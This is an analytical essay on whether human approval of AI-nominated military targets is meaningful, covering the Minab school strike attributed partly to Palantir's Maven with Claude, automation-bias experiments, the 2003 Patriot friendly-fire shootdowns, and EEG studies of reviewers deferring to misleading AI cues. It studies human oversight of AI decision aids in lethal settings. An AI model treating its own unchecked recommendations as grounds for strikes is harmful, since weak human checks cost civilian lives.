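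It is also unclear what some of the figures measure. O'Connor's figure of 1,000 refers to targets that the two countries struck. The Decoder, a technology news site, instead says that roughly 1,000 targets were suggested on the first day by Maven, Palantir software that had Anthropic's language model Claude built into it. If both figures were exact, the military rejected almost nothing that the software suggested. More likely, reports repeated the same round number but changed whether it meant targets suggested or targets struck.

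None of this shows that the reviews were careful. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told Newsweek that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence and make sure that a target is legitimate. This is an informed judgment, not a measurement. Measuring the window would require records of when each reviewer opened a file, what else they consulted and when they approved the target, and the Pentagon has not published any such records for Iran.

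### The school at Minab

One of the first day's targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that an American airstrike with two cruise missiles killed 157 people there, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from 156 to at least 175. US officials have confirmed American involvement to reporters, but as of September the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

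The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Air Force Times, citing Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, reports that the school was inside the Guards' compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website. An American intelligence analyst flagged the changes at the site in 2019, but nobody saw the note, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that senior officers ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence.

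Bloomberg, as summarized by EconoTimes, reported that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack. It also reported that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted the recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg links this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Bloomberg's sources were people involved in an internal review that the Pentagon has not released.

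Press accounts assign the blame differently. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) overstates the article, which lists reliance on Palantir's system as one contributing factor alongside outdated intelligence and reduced staffing. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blames people instead. Officials also told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was an unlikely cause and that ordinary human error was more likely. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups Minab with the American strikes on an Afghan medical facility in 2015 and on misidentified people in Afghanistan in 2021.

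These accounts are more compatible than their headlines. An old record can produce a wrong nomination, and a reviewer who trusts the software too much can then approve it, so correcting either fault might have saved the school.

Minab also shows why perfunctory approval cannot be defined by how long a review takes. Semafor points out that people reviewing the site from old information, without comparing satellite photos from different years, had little cause to question its military label. A reviewer who compared Maven's recommendation with the military's own record would have found that they agreed, presumably because the recommendation came from that record, and spending longer on the comparison would not have exposed the error. Comparing a recent satellite image with an old one would have shown the new wall and a separate entrance. A search for the school's website, which takes a minute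 or two, might have shown them too.

This is a problem for the House bill that would have commanders check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. As far as anyone has reported, people compiled the old record of the Minab site, so a reviewer could have consulted it, satisfied a literal reading of the rule and approved the school. The Yeshiva World reports that since the strike, Central Command has instead tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. That could catch the next such mistake if the software examines new images, but if it searches the same records, it will confirm them.

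In March, investigators began interviewing the service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, Representative Jason Crow asked the defence secretary for a release date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections of 3 November. The Pentagon had not published the findings by 26 November, so the public does not know who approved the site or what that person looked at. It is also unclear whether Maven's recommendation changed the outcome, because the building was on an American target list, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reported within two weeks of the strike, and might have been on it without Maven. Minab is good evidence that the American process missed a mistake it could have found, but weaker evidence that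 a particular officer's approval was perfunctory.

### What the signature establishes

A recorded approval identifies the person who had authority over the attack. It shows that the procedure gave that person a formal chance to refuse, and it gives investigators someone to question. These are advantages over a weapon that selects and attacks a target by itself, where nobody may have considered that target.

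Public statements about human control often include only the claim that a person made the final decision. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). Both may well be right about the human's role, but neither statement indicates what the human examined.

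A formal power to refuse can also be hard to use. Officers probably strike out fewer names when their superiors are shouting for more targets, even though their authority is the same, and their signatures would be identical either way.

A signature on one strike also gives no information about the total number of strikes. Ben Daniel argues that the laws of war apply to each attack separately, so an army can defend thousands of approvals one by one while nobody answers for the total. He uses this point to support a much larger accusation, that Israel used AI to carry out a genocide, but the point holds without the accusation. An officer who approves a strike on one house does not thereby approve the number of houses the army will hit that night, and may not even know it.

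Investigators would learn more from records of refusals than from signatures. If 10 percent of nominations are wrong and the mistakes fall at random, the chance that forty names are all correct is 0.9 to the power of 40, or about 1.5 percent. An officer who approves all forty has therefore almost certainly approved someone by mistake. Investigators would also need the reason for each refusal, because an officer can refuse some names without checking properly. B., for example, would have refused the women and nobody else. Neither Israel nor the United States has published such records.

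## How automation bias affects people who check machine output

An officer who approves a wrong name shows automation bias if they were free to check and refuse it but followed the software instead of looking for evidence. Training in how to question software could help that officer, but not one who approves the name because a superior has forbidden questions, since that officer is obeying an order.

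Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. For example, an officer may assume that a building is still a barracks because the software gave no warning that it had become a school. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when an officer approves as a target a man the software wrongly nominated.

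Automation bias is closely related to complacency, in which people who assume that a machine is working stop monitoring it carefully. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, found that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention. Time pressure differs from complacency because someone with ten seconds to decide may want to check the machine's output but be unable to.

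Following a machine can be sensible. Suppose a tool identifies 95 of 100 aircraft correctly, while its operator, working alone, identifies only 80. An operator who always follows the tool makes 5 mistakes instead of 20, and those 5 mistakes don't by themselves show automation bias. To demonstrate bias, researchers have to show that people using the machine miss things they would have caught without it, or that they follow it despite having better evidence in plain view.

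### Students in a flight simulator

Much of the later work builds on an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. They tested 80 students on a basic flight simulator and gave half of them a computer aid. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described the results as cause for alarm about modern cockpits. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

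Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also watching a set of gauges and a map. Over eight sessions, 100 events on the gauges or the map required the student to press a button. The aid was meant to announce each event and recommend a response, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The researchers told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were.

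Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 percent, although the correct reading was on the same screen. On average they thought the aid's instructions were right 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, so blind faith in the aid doesn't explain these errors. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more events and followed more wrong instructions.

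Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. Whether a targeting tool is worth using depends on how much harm each mistake does, which a count of correct responses doesn't measure.

In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tried several ways of reducing the errors. Adding a second crew member, displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction, and telling students they had to verify made no difference. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors. These students followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the normal training, but they missed as many unannounced events as before.

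### Military tasks

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, applied the idea of automation bias to time-critical military decision aids in 2004. She argued that time pressure can make the bias worse, and advised against high levels of automation in command and control. In an experiment on one such task, planning Tomahawk missile strikes, people used the automation significantly more often under time pressure, but the researchers found no significant change in how they approached the problem. More frequent use of a tool is weak evidence of bias unless the tool is wrong and the user could have known that.

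*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

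Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. With AI advice, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background switched in about 20 percent of cases, those with a little more in 25 percent, and those with the most in 16 percent. They compare this to the overconfidence of beginners. However, switching is a crude measure of bias, because much of the advice was right and people who took it improved their answers.

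In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3 percent of cases and the public in 18.2 percent. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whereas the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

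These results are encouraging, but they don't show that military training caused the difference. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar. The public also averaged only 52 percent in the practice rounds, barely above chance, while the cadets averaged 77 percent. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but many members of the public had good reason to doubt their first answer.

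Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much heavier reliance in a simulated drone mission. In their first experiment, 135 participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

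When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58 percent of cases. Their initial answers were right 72 percent of the time, but after a disagreement this fell to 54 percent. They still used some judgment, because accuracy would have fallen to about 46 percent if they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often. The symbol was gone, so they could not check it, and they did not know that the advice was random. Deferring to a partner who seems competent is reasonable when one's own memory is shaky. The task resembles the position of an officer who has to approve a nomination without access to the intelligence behind it, although Holbrook and colleagues did not intend it to model real targeting procedures.

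People influenced by a machine may not say that they deferred to it. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, gave participants advice from either a robot or a human and asked them to explain their choices. No more than 8 percent ever wrote that they were simply following the adviser, and the rate was similar for robots and humans. The study suggests that the advice instead changed how participants weighed moral considerations. If so, asking officers whether they merely obeyed the software would miss much of its influence.

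### What makes the bias stronger or weaker

People find it harder to catch a machine's mistakes when it has a good track record. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in a hundred files has some reason to look less closely at the next. The more accurate tool may still make fewer mistakes overall, but the reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of them.

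Experience reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A wrong suggestion cut the share of correct ratings from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

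Workload matters most for complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not cure it. The evidence on time limits is less clear. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched to AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both allowed less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the time limit may not have been the cause. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

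Telling people that they will have to answer for their decisions may not reduce automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this with pilots in airline-style cockpits in 1998 and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Some pilots also remembered seeing cues that had not been there, so an officer who sincerely recalls checking a target could be mistaken in the same way.

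Judging before seeing the advice seems to help, though the evidence is preliminary. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026), people judged whether two photographs showed the same face, and their performance dropped steeply when the AI was wrong. The paper cites earlier findings that people rely less on wrong advice if they receive it only as a second opinion. However, Holbrook's participants made an initial judgment every time and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), people could choose when to ask for advice, but they still relied on it too much once they had asked.

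### Rejecting sound advice

People also ignore correct machine output, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In the same face-matching study, participants who did not see the advice made more mistakes in the cases where it would have been correct. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the researchers, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

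Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of trials and the public in 45 percent, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. These figures look inflated. The cadets' 516 trials are about the number expected if the count included every easy round with AI advice, even those where the advice matched the cadet's first answer. Participants who answered correctly at first and saw the AI agree would then be counted as rejecting its advice because they did not switch.

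*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study mostly of nurses, measured both errors more directly. Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, or half. They rejected 112 of 680 correct ones, or 16 percent, although this includes 26 unrecorded decisions. They were about 1.7 times as likely to accept a correct recommendation as a wrong one. If 90 percent of a machine's recommendations were right, a check of that quality would raise the share among the accepted ones to about 94 percent, but it would also reject about one in six of the correct ones.

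### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Writers on automation bias often cite these incidents as a military example.

As the Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The system sent the aircraft an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but no answer came, and the crew fired. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about a minute to decide and complied with their rules of engagement.

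The British inquiry's findings partly support the automation-bias explanation. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the inquiry also blamed overly broad classification criteria, a probable fault in the aircraft's identification equipment, and missing identification codes at the battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. Skitka's students ignored accurate gauges on the same screen, whereas this crew had little else to check. The crew's decision is therefore better described as trained reliance on the system under time pressure than as a failure to look at other information.

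After this incident, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so units kept their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had helped investigate both shootdowns, describes how this safeguard failed. Radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. In automatic mode, a ready launcher fires at whatever the computer has classified as a ballistic missile. There was no missile, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18 instead.

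The officer had not meant to approve a launch, so this was not a simple case of approving bad advice. The officer either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. An Army board thought there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this hindsight.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) attributes automation bias to the operators but traces it to decisions that others had made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but the Army did not cover this in operators' training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing according to which officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had declined. *A System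 Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis on the Tornado, also looks for causes throughout the command structure instead of blaming the crew.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, also found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board noted that this approach suited heavy missile attacks, but the war involved only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. If the software had misidentified one flight in 4,000 as a missile, it would have produced about as many false alarms as there were real engagements. The board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. The evidence that the Army taught its crews to trust Patriot too much is strong, but what individual operators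 were thinking is much less certain.

The Air Force then overcorrected. According to Hawley, it barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, although ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to ask. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the defended areas, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done.

### From the laboratory to an officer approving strikes

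The experiments do not provide a single error rate that can be applied to officers who approve strikes. The share of cases in which participants followed wrong advice ranged from 8 percent among the cadets to 65 percent among Skitka's students. The general finding that people with very different training let wrong advice override their own evidence or skills applies to these officers better than the specific rates do.

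Some features of the laboratory studies probably exaggerate the bias. The face-matching researchers point out that mistakes had no consequences for their participants, which may have encouraged them to agree with the AI. An officer about to order a bombing has a far stronger reason to look again. Other features probably understate the bias. The cadets judged ten aircraft in a survey that took about 12 minutes, whereas an officer may review names for weeks while superiors demand more targets. The officer's software is also probably right more often than the cadets' adviser, which makes its mistakes harder to catch.

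Checking a strike also takes much more work than checking a gauge. Skitka's students could have caught the aid's mistakes at a glance, but an officer may have to search another database, request a new satellite image or call an analyst. If people skip even a one-second check, officers will be tempted to skip one that takes an hour.

Errors of omission are the largest gap in the military research. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not detect them, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The best evidence on omission therefore comes from 1990s studies of students watching gauges. But an officer makes this kind of error by approving a strike on a building when nothing in the file shows that it is a school, and more scepticism about the software's recommendations might not prevent it.

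Automation bias also cannot explain every careless approval. Kahn and colleagues note that if an army's procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation causes the resulting errors, not the operator's psychology. They doubt early reports that officers had only seconds to review Lavender's nominations, and attribute Lavender's use to the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If the early reports are right, the army's permissive policy explains the quick approvals, but automation bias might still explain why officers who were free to check did not.

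## Whether brain signals escape automation bias

Automation bias distorts the answers people give, but their brains may have processed the evidence correctly before they answered. Suppose software marks an ordinary truck as a target and a hurried operator agrees. Just before the operator pressed the button, their visual system was responding to the truck itself. If the operator deferred to the software only after that, an EEG recording from that moment could be better evidence about the truck than the operator's answer. An officer's signature can't provide such evidence, because the officer signs after deferring.

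Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*. They work at Queen's University Belfast, the University of Essex, Liverpool John Moores University and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which funded the study.

### A drone search with misleading cues

Seventeen participants wore a virtual-reality headset and an EEG cap and watched the ground from a simulated drone. Each saw 300 objects, two-fifths of them targets. As an object came into view, a frame appeared around it, red if an AI had classified the object as a target and blue if it had not. Participants had 2.5 seconds to press a "target" or "non-target" button, and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They knew that the AI made mistakes. The results below come from the half of the objects that appeared in dim light, a condition the researchers call high workload.

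The participants worked alone, and the researchers later combined their recordings into simulated teams, as a collaborative brain-computer interface would. Such interfaces pool EEG from several people, either by merging the recordings before a classifier labels them or by labelling each recording separately and combining the labels by vote. Si and colleagues merged recordings from pairs of viewers and used no AI cues. Baker and colleagues used a vote that gave more weight to labels with higher classifier confidence. Valeriani, O'Flynn and colleagues (2022) added an artificial agent to teams that had to assess danger zones in an imagined pandemic, and used brain recordings to estimate people's confidence and trust.

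| Eight-person teams, high workload | Correct cues | Wrong cues | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 99.0% | 42.6% | 89.4% |
| EEG only | about 96% (calculated) | 68.3% | 91.4% |
| EEG and stated confidence combined | 99.6% | 63.2% | 93.3% |

When the cue was wrong, the majority vote did worse than chance. Weighting votes by stated confidence raised the score only to 54.4 percent, well below the score from EEG alone. The best individual in each team averaged 82.6 percent, although a real team would not know in advance who that was. Some people evidently resisted the wrong cues well, so an armed force might gain more by testing its operators and relying on the best than by giving everyone an EEG cap.

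The scores also reveal how often the AI was wrong. If *w* is the share of wrong cues, the majority vote's results give:

89.35 = 99.00 × (1 − *w*) + 42.65 × *w*, so *w* ≈ 0.17

Each participant therefore saw about 26 wrong cues in dim light. The same calculation gives the 96 percent in the table for EEG with correct cues. Replacing the majority vote with EEG would lower accuracy by about 3 percentage points when the AI was right and raise it by about 26 when the AI was wrong. These effects cancel out when the AI is wrong about 10 percent of the time. With a more accurate AI, the majority vote would make fewer mistakes overall, although EEG might still be worth using if the mistakes it prevented were the most harmful ones.

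The most direct evidence for a preserved signal comes from trials in which participants followed a wrong cue. Their averaged EEG still differed between targets and non-targets, most clearly 250 to 300 milliseconds after the frame appeared. Baker and colleagues call this a "Truth Signal" and propose using it as a channel of "Implicit Dissent". If a team agreed with the AI but its members' EEG indicated the opposite, the system would prompt them to reconsider, so a false alarm would lead only to an unnecessary second look.

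### What the classifier may have read

The researchers fitted a separate classifier to each participant. This required trials marked as correct or incorrect decisions, which the researchers could mark because they had built the scenery and knew the right answers. An armed force could train classifiers the same way in exercises, but it would have to assume that they still worked on real targets.

According to the methods, the classifier predicts whether the participant's decision is correct. The team simulation, however, needs a vote for "target" or "non-target", and the paper does not explain how the prediction becomes a vote. The obvious way is to keep the participant's answer if the classifier predicts that it is correct and reverse it otherwise. But then the EEG vote would depend on the answer that the cue had biased, and it would not be available until the participant had pressed a button.

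The researchers may also not have fully separated training data from test data. They chose the EEG features using training data only, but they describe applying each participant's finished classifier to all of that participant's valid trials, which would include some it had learned from. A classifier usually scores better on those, so the 68.3 percent may be too high.

The revised paper gives two incompatible accounts of what the classifier relied on in dim light. In one, it relied on strong or variable signals over the frontal and motor areas, which the paper interprets as mental effort. In the other, it relied on voltages at about 270 milliseconds, mostly from the back and sides of the head, which the paper interprets as early vision. The first account may be left over from an earlier version. Only the second supports the idea that the classifier recovered what the participant saw before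 the participant deferred to the AI.

Baker and colleagues argue that the classifier succeeded by using the earlier response and bypassing the P300, which they say the deceptive AI corrupted. They infer this from comparing bright and dim conditions, so the dim light may have corrupted the P300 instead. But if they are right, their result is evidence against the P300-based confirmation that DARPA tested.

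The reported link between confidence and accuracy is harder to interpret. With wrong cues, participants' confidence had a weak positive correlation with accuracy, 0.158, while the figure for EEG was −0.236. Taken literally, the negative figure means the classifier was right less often when it was more confident, so weighting its votes by confidence would favour the less accurate ones. The accompanying graph suggests another reading, in which the EEG was most accurate, at about 68 percent, on trials where participants felt least sure. That would be useful, but it would not justify the weighting. The paper claims the negative correlation proves that the EEG carried information independent of the participants' biased judgment, but it does not prove this on either reading.

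The size of the simulation adds less certainty than it seems to. Seventeen people can form 24,310 teams of eight, and the researchers simulated more than 11.7 million decisions across all team sizes. But the simulated decisions for wrong cues in dim light all come from about 440 real ones (17 people times 26 trials). The paper's very large test statistics mostly reflect how often the simulation reused the same recordings.

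Pooled EEG results also overstate how well the method would check one person's approval. With wrong cues, two-person EEG teams scored 60.7 percent, and one person's EEG would presumably have done no better. To reach 68.3 percent, an army would need eight people wearing EEG caps to look at every nomination.

### Later tests by the same group

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) varied when the cue appeared. A fast AI coloured the frame at once and was right 78 percent of the time, while a slow AI took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90 percent of the time.

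When the fast AI was wrong, individuals averaged 50.2 percent. Eight-person teams reached 74.1 percent when quicker answers counted for more, and 81.8 percent when the researchers added EEG. When the slow AI was wrong, individuals averaged 61.1 percent, but eight-person teams scored 100 percent without any EEG. In this case, EEG helped only smaller teams, for example raising four-person teams from 85.9 to 92.8 percent.

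The perfect score is surprising, because a majority vote among eight people who are each right 61.1 percent of the time and err independently is right only about 73 percent of the time. The explanation is probably that some participants answered before the slow cue appeared, so giving quick answers more weight would favour people the cue had not yet influenced. The score is also based on only about 15 wrong cues per person. The two AIs differed in accuracy as well as speed, so the delay may not explain the whole difference.

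If people who answer before the cue escape its influence, an army could protect their judgment without recording their brains, by asking for an answer first and showing the machine's nomination afterwards. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) supports keeping the two judgments separate. It models the accuracy of a person who receives advice as the sum of three cases:

- both the person and the AI are right
- the person is right, the AI is wrong, and the person rejects the advice
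- the person is wrong, the AI is right, and the person accepts the advice

People who can't tell good advice from bad can't gain much from an AI's correct advice when they are wrong without also being misled by its wrong advice when they are right. Combining independent judgments often does better, though not always. If the AI is much more accurate than the person, accepting most of its advice can work best.

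The EEG classifier in the timing study may also have detected participants' movements rather than what they saw. For the fast AI, the software that chose the best settings mostly selected trials in which participants answered within 0.8 seconds. The recordings ran for 0.8 seconds after the frame appeared, so they would have included the button press.

*Decoding Decision Correctness from EEG Under High Cognitive Workload in Virtual Reality* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by ending each recording 100 milliseconds before the press. It also tests each classifier on a person whose data was not used to train it. This is the most careful of the three studies, but it describes no AI advice, so it tests whether EEG can reveal a person's mistakes, not their deference to a machine.

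In dim light, the 23 participants were right about 78 percent of the time. The classifier correctly labelled 61.4 percent of their decisions as right or wrong. It identified 64.8 percent of the right decisions but only 46.3 percent of the wrong ones. At those rates, it would flag about 104 of the 224 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions, along with 273 correct decisions. About 28 percent of the flagged decisions would be wrong, compared with 22 percent of all decisions.

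The researchers compare the 61.4 percent accuracy with a chance level of 50 percent, which is too low because most decisions were right. A program that flagged the same number of decisions at random would have scored about 57 percent, and one that never flagged any would have scored 78 percent.

The EEG did better when the researchers pooled it to settle tied votes. With 16 people, it settled 88.2 percent of ties correctly in dim light, compared with 99.4 percent when votes were weighted by stated confidence. In daylight, participants made few mistakes for a classifier to learn from. The EEG caught only 12.3 percent of those mistakes, and using it to break ties in teams of eight pushed accuracy down towards 10 percent. A system that used this signal would therefore need a rule for when to ignore it.

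The success of stated confidence qualifies the 2025 paper's claim that participants suffered a "Metacognitive Collapse", meaning they lost track of how reliable their own judgments were. Heavy workload alone evidently does not cause this, but the studies leave open the possibility that misleading cues do.

Baker and colleagues argue that EEG has a compensating advantage because it is available before a person answers, whereas stated confidence comes afterwards. That may matter to a pilot, but hardly to an officer approving a target, who could state a confidence level in a second or two. The advantage is also only partly real in this experiment, because the researchers used the time of each button press to decide where to end the EEG recording for that response, and a live system could not know that time in advance.

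### How a nomination can change the response

The argument for EEG depends on the machine's cue affecting the answer but not the brain signal. But in the 2025 experiment, and with the fast AI in the timing study, participants saw the cue as soon as the frame appeared, so it could have influenced the brain signal from the start, even in a recording made before they answered.

Cues change the P300. The review *An event-related potentials account of brain predictive coding* reports that the P300 is larger when a cue turns out to be wrong, and treats it as a sign of a violated expectation. In the task used in *P300 response modulation reflects breaches of non-probabilistic expectations*, a cue predicted where a target would appear. The cue's general reliability changed how fast people reacted, but the P300 depended only on whether the target appeared where the cue had pointed.

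People produce similar responses when they disagree with a machine. *A Quantum Model of Trust Calibration in Human–AI Interactions* found a larger voltage 300 to 500 milliseconds after an AI's feedback contradicted the participant's judgment. Only a quarter of the trials contained contradictions, so their rarity may explain the response, and the researchers urge caution. *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles* found a larger P300 when a self-driving vehicle resolved a moral dilemma differently than the viewer would have.

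This creates a problem for neural confirmation. If software tells an operator that the next image shows a rocket launcher, and it does, the P300 may be smaller than usual because the operator expected it. If the image shows a tractor instead, the surprise caused by the software's mistake may produce a large P300, which a classifier could take as confirmation of a rocket launcher.

A classifier could confuse surprise with recognition, but this is a risk and not a demonstrated failure, because the studies used simple cues and a classifier trained on both responses might learn to separate them. Designers can reduce the risk by hiding whether the software nominated each image as a target. This works if most images in the stream contain no target, but not if the operator knows that the software nominated every image.

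Signals that arise earlier than the P300 can also be biased. In *Prior probability cues bias sensory encoding with increasing task exposure* (Walsh, McGovern and colleagues, 2024), 12 people judged which of two overlapping striped patterns had the higher contrast. One pattern flickered 20 times a second and the other 25. Flicker produces activity at the same frequency in the visual part of the brain, so the researchers could measure the response to each pattern separately. Before each judgment, an arrow pointed to the right answer, pointed to the wrong one or gave no information.

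A wrong arrow lowered accuracy by about 22 percentage points compared with an uninformative one. It also slightly reduced the difference between the brain's responses to the two patterns, which is the visual evidence behind the choice. The arrows affected preparation to press a button from the earliest trials, but affected the visual evidence only with long practice. Participants completed 5,750 trials on average.

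Walsh and colleagues' results therefore partly support the argument for EEG. In beginners, a misleading cue seems to act mainly on the response, leaving usable evidence in the visual signal. With practice, the cue also begins to weaken that evidence. This effect was subtle and did not erase the signal, but operators who have used the same software for months would be more like these participants than Baker's, who saw 300 objects each.

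### Watching a machine make a mistake

A different brain response might reveal that an officer has noticed a bad nomination. When people press the wrong button, EEG shows a negative wave about 50 milliseconds later and a positive one at about 200 to 300 milliseconds. Researchers call these error-related potentials. Weaker versions appear when people watch someone else make a mistake. Gielas describes early experiments that used these responses to correct AI systems and robots, and suggests they could one day help keep military systems in line with human intentions.

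In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) studied how these responses relate to trust. Participants watched what they took to be a machine-learning algorithm name the middle letter in a row of five. In some blocks it was right 90 percent of the time, and in others 60 percent. The early negative wave did not differ between the conditions, but a later positive wave was larger when the more reliable algorithm made a mistake.

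That is encouraging, because people tend to overlook mistakes by a reliable machine. However, the participants had no other task and could see the right answer. An officer who does not know that a listed man is a plumber cannot notice the mistake, so the officer's brain will not signal it.

Training a classifier to detect these responses raises the same difficulty. *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026) had participants watch an agent move through a maze and report its mistakes. It based the classification on those reports because the timing of the response depends on when a person becomes aware of the mistake. A classifier trained this way may not help when a person fails to notice a mistake.

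The response also doesn't reliably measure how much someone trusts the machine. In *Learning From the Slips of Others*, an earlier experiment with the same kind of task, people who reported more trust had larger positive waves after the algorithm's mistakes. Stites and colleagues found the opposite for their later wave in one condition, where the algorithm was biased and right 60 percent of the time. An evaluator could instead test whether an officer trusts the software too much by slipping nominations known to be wrong into the list and counting how many the officer refuses.

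### Monitoring the people who approve

Gielas proposes using EEG to monitor the reviewer instead of judging the target. If a passive interface detected that a soldier was overloaded, the system could pass the decision to someone under less strain. A person would still judge the target deliberately, and the monitoring would aim to ensure that this person was fit to do so.

Brain recordings could detect some bad reviews. A recording might show that an officer was drowsy for the last hour of a night shift, which would be a good reason for someone else to recheck the names approved in that hour. It could also give a commander early warning that the pace of work was exhausting the staff.

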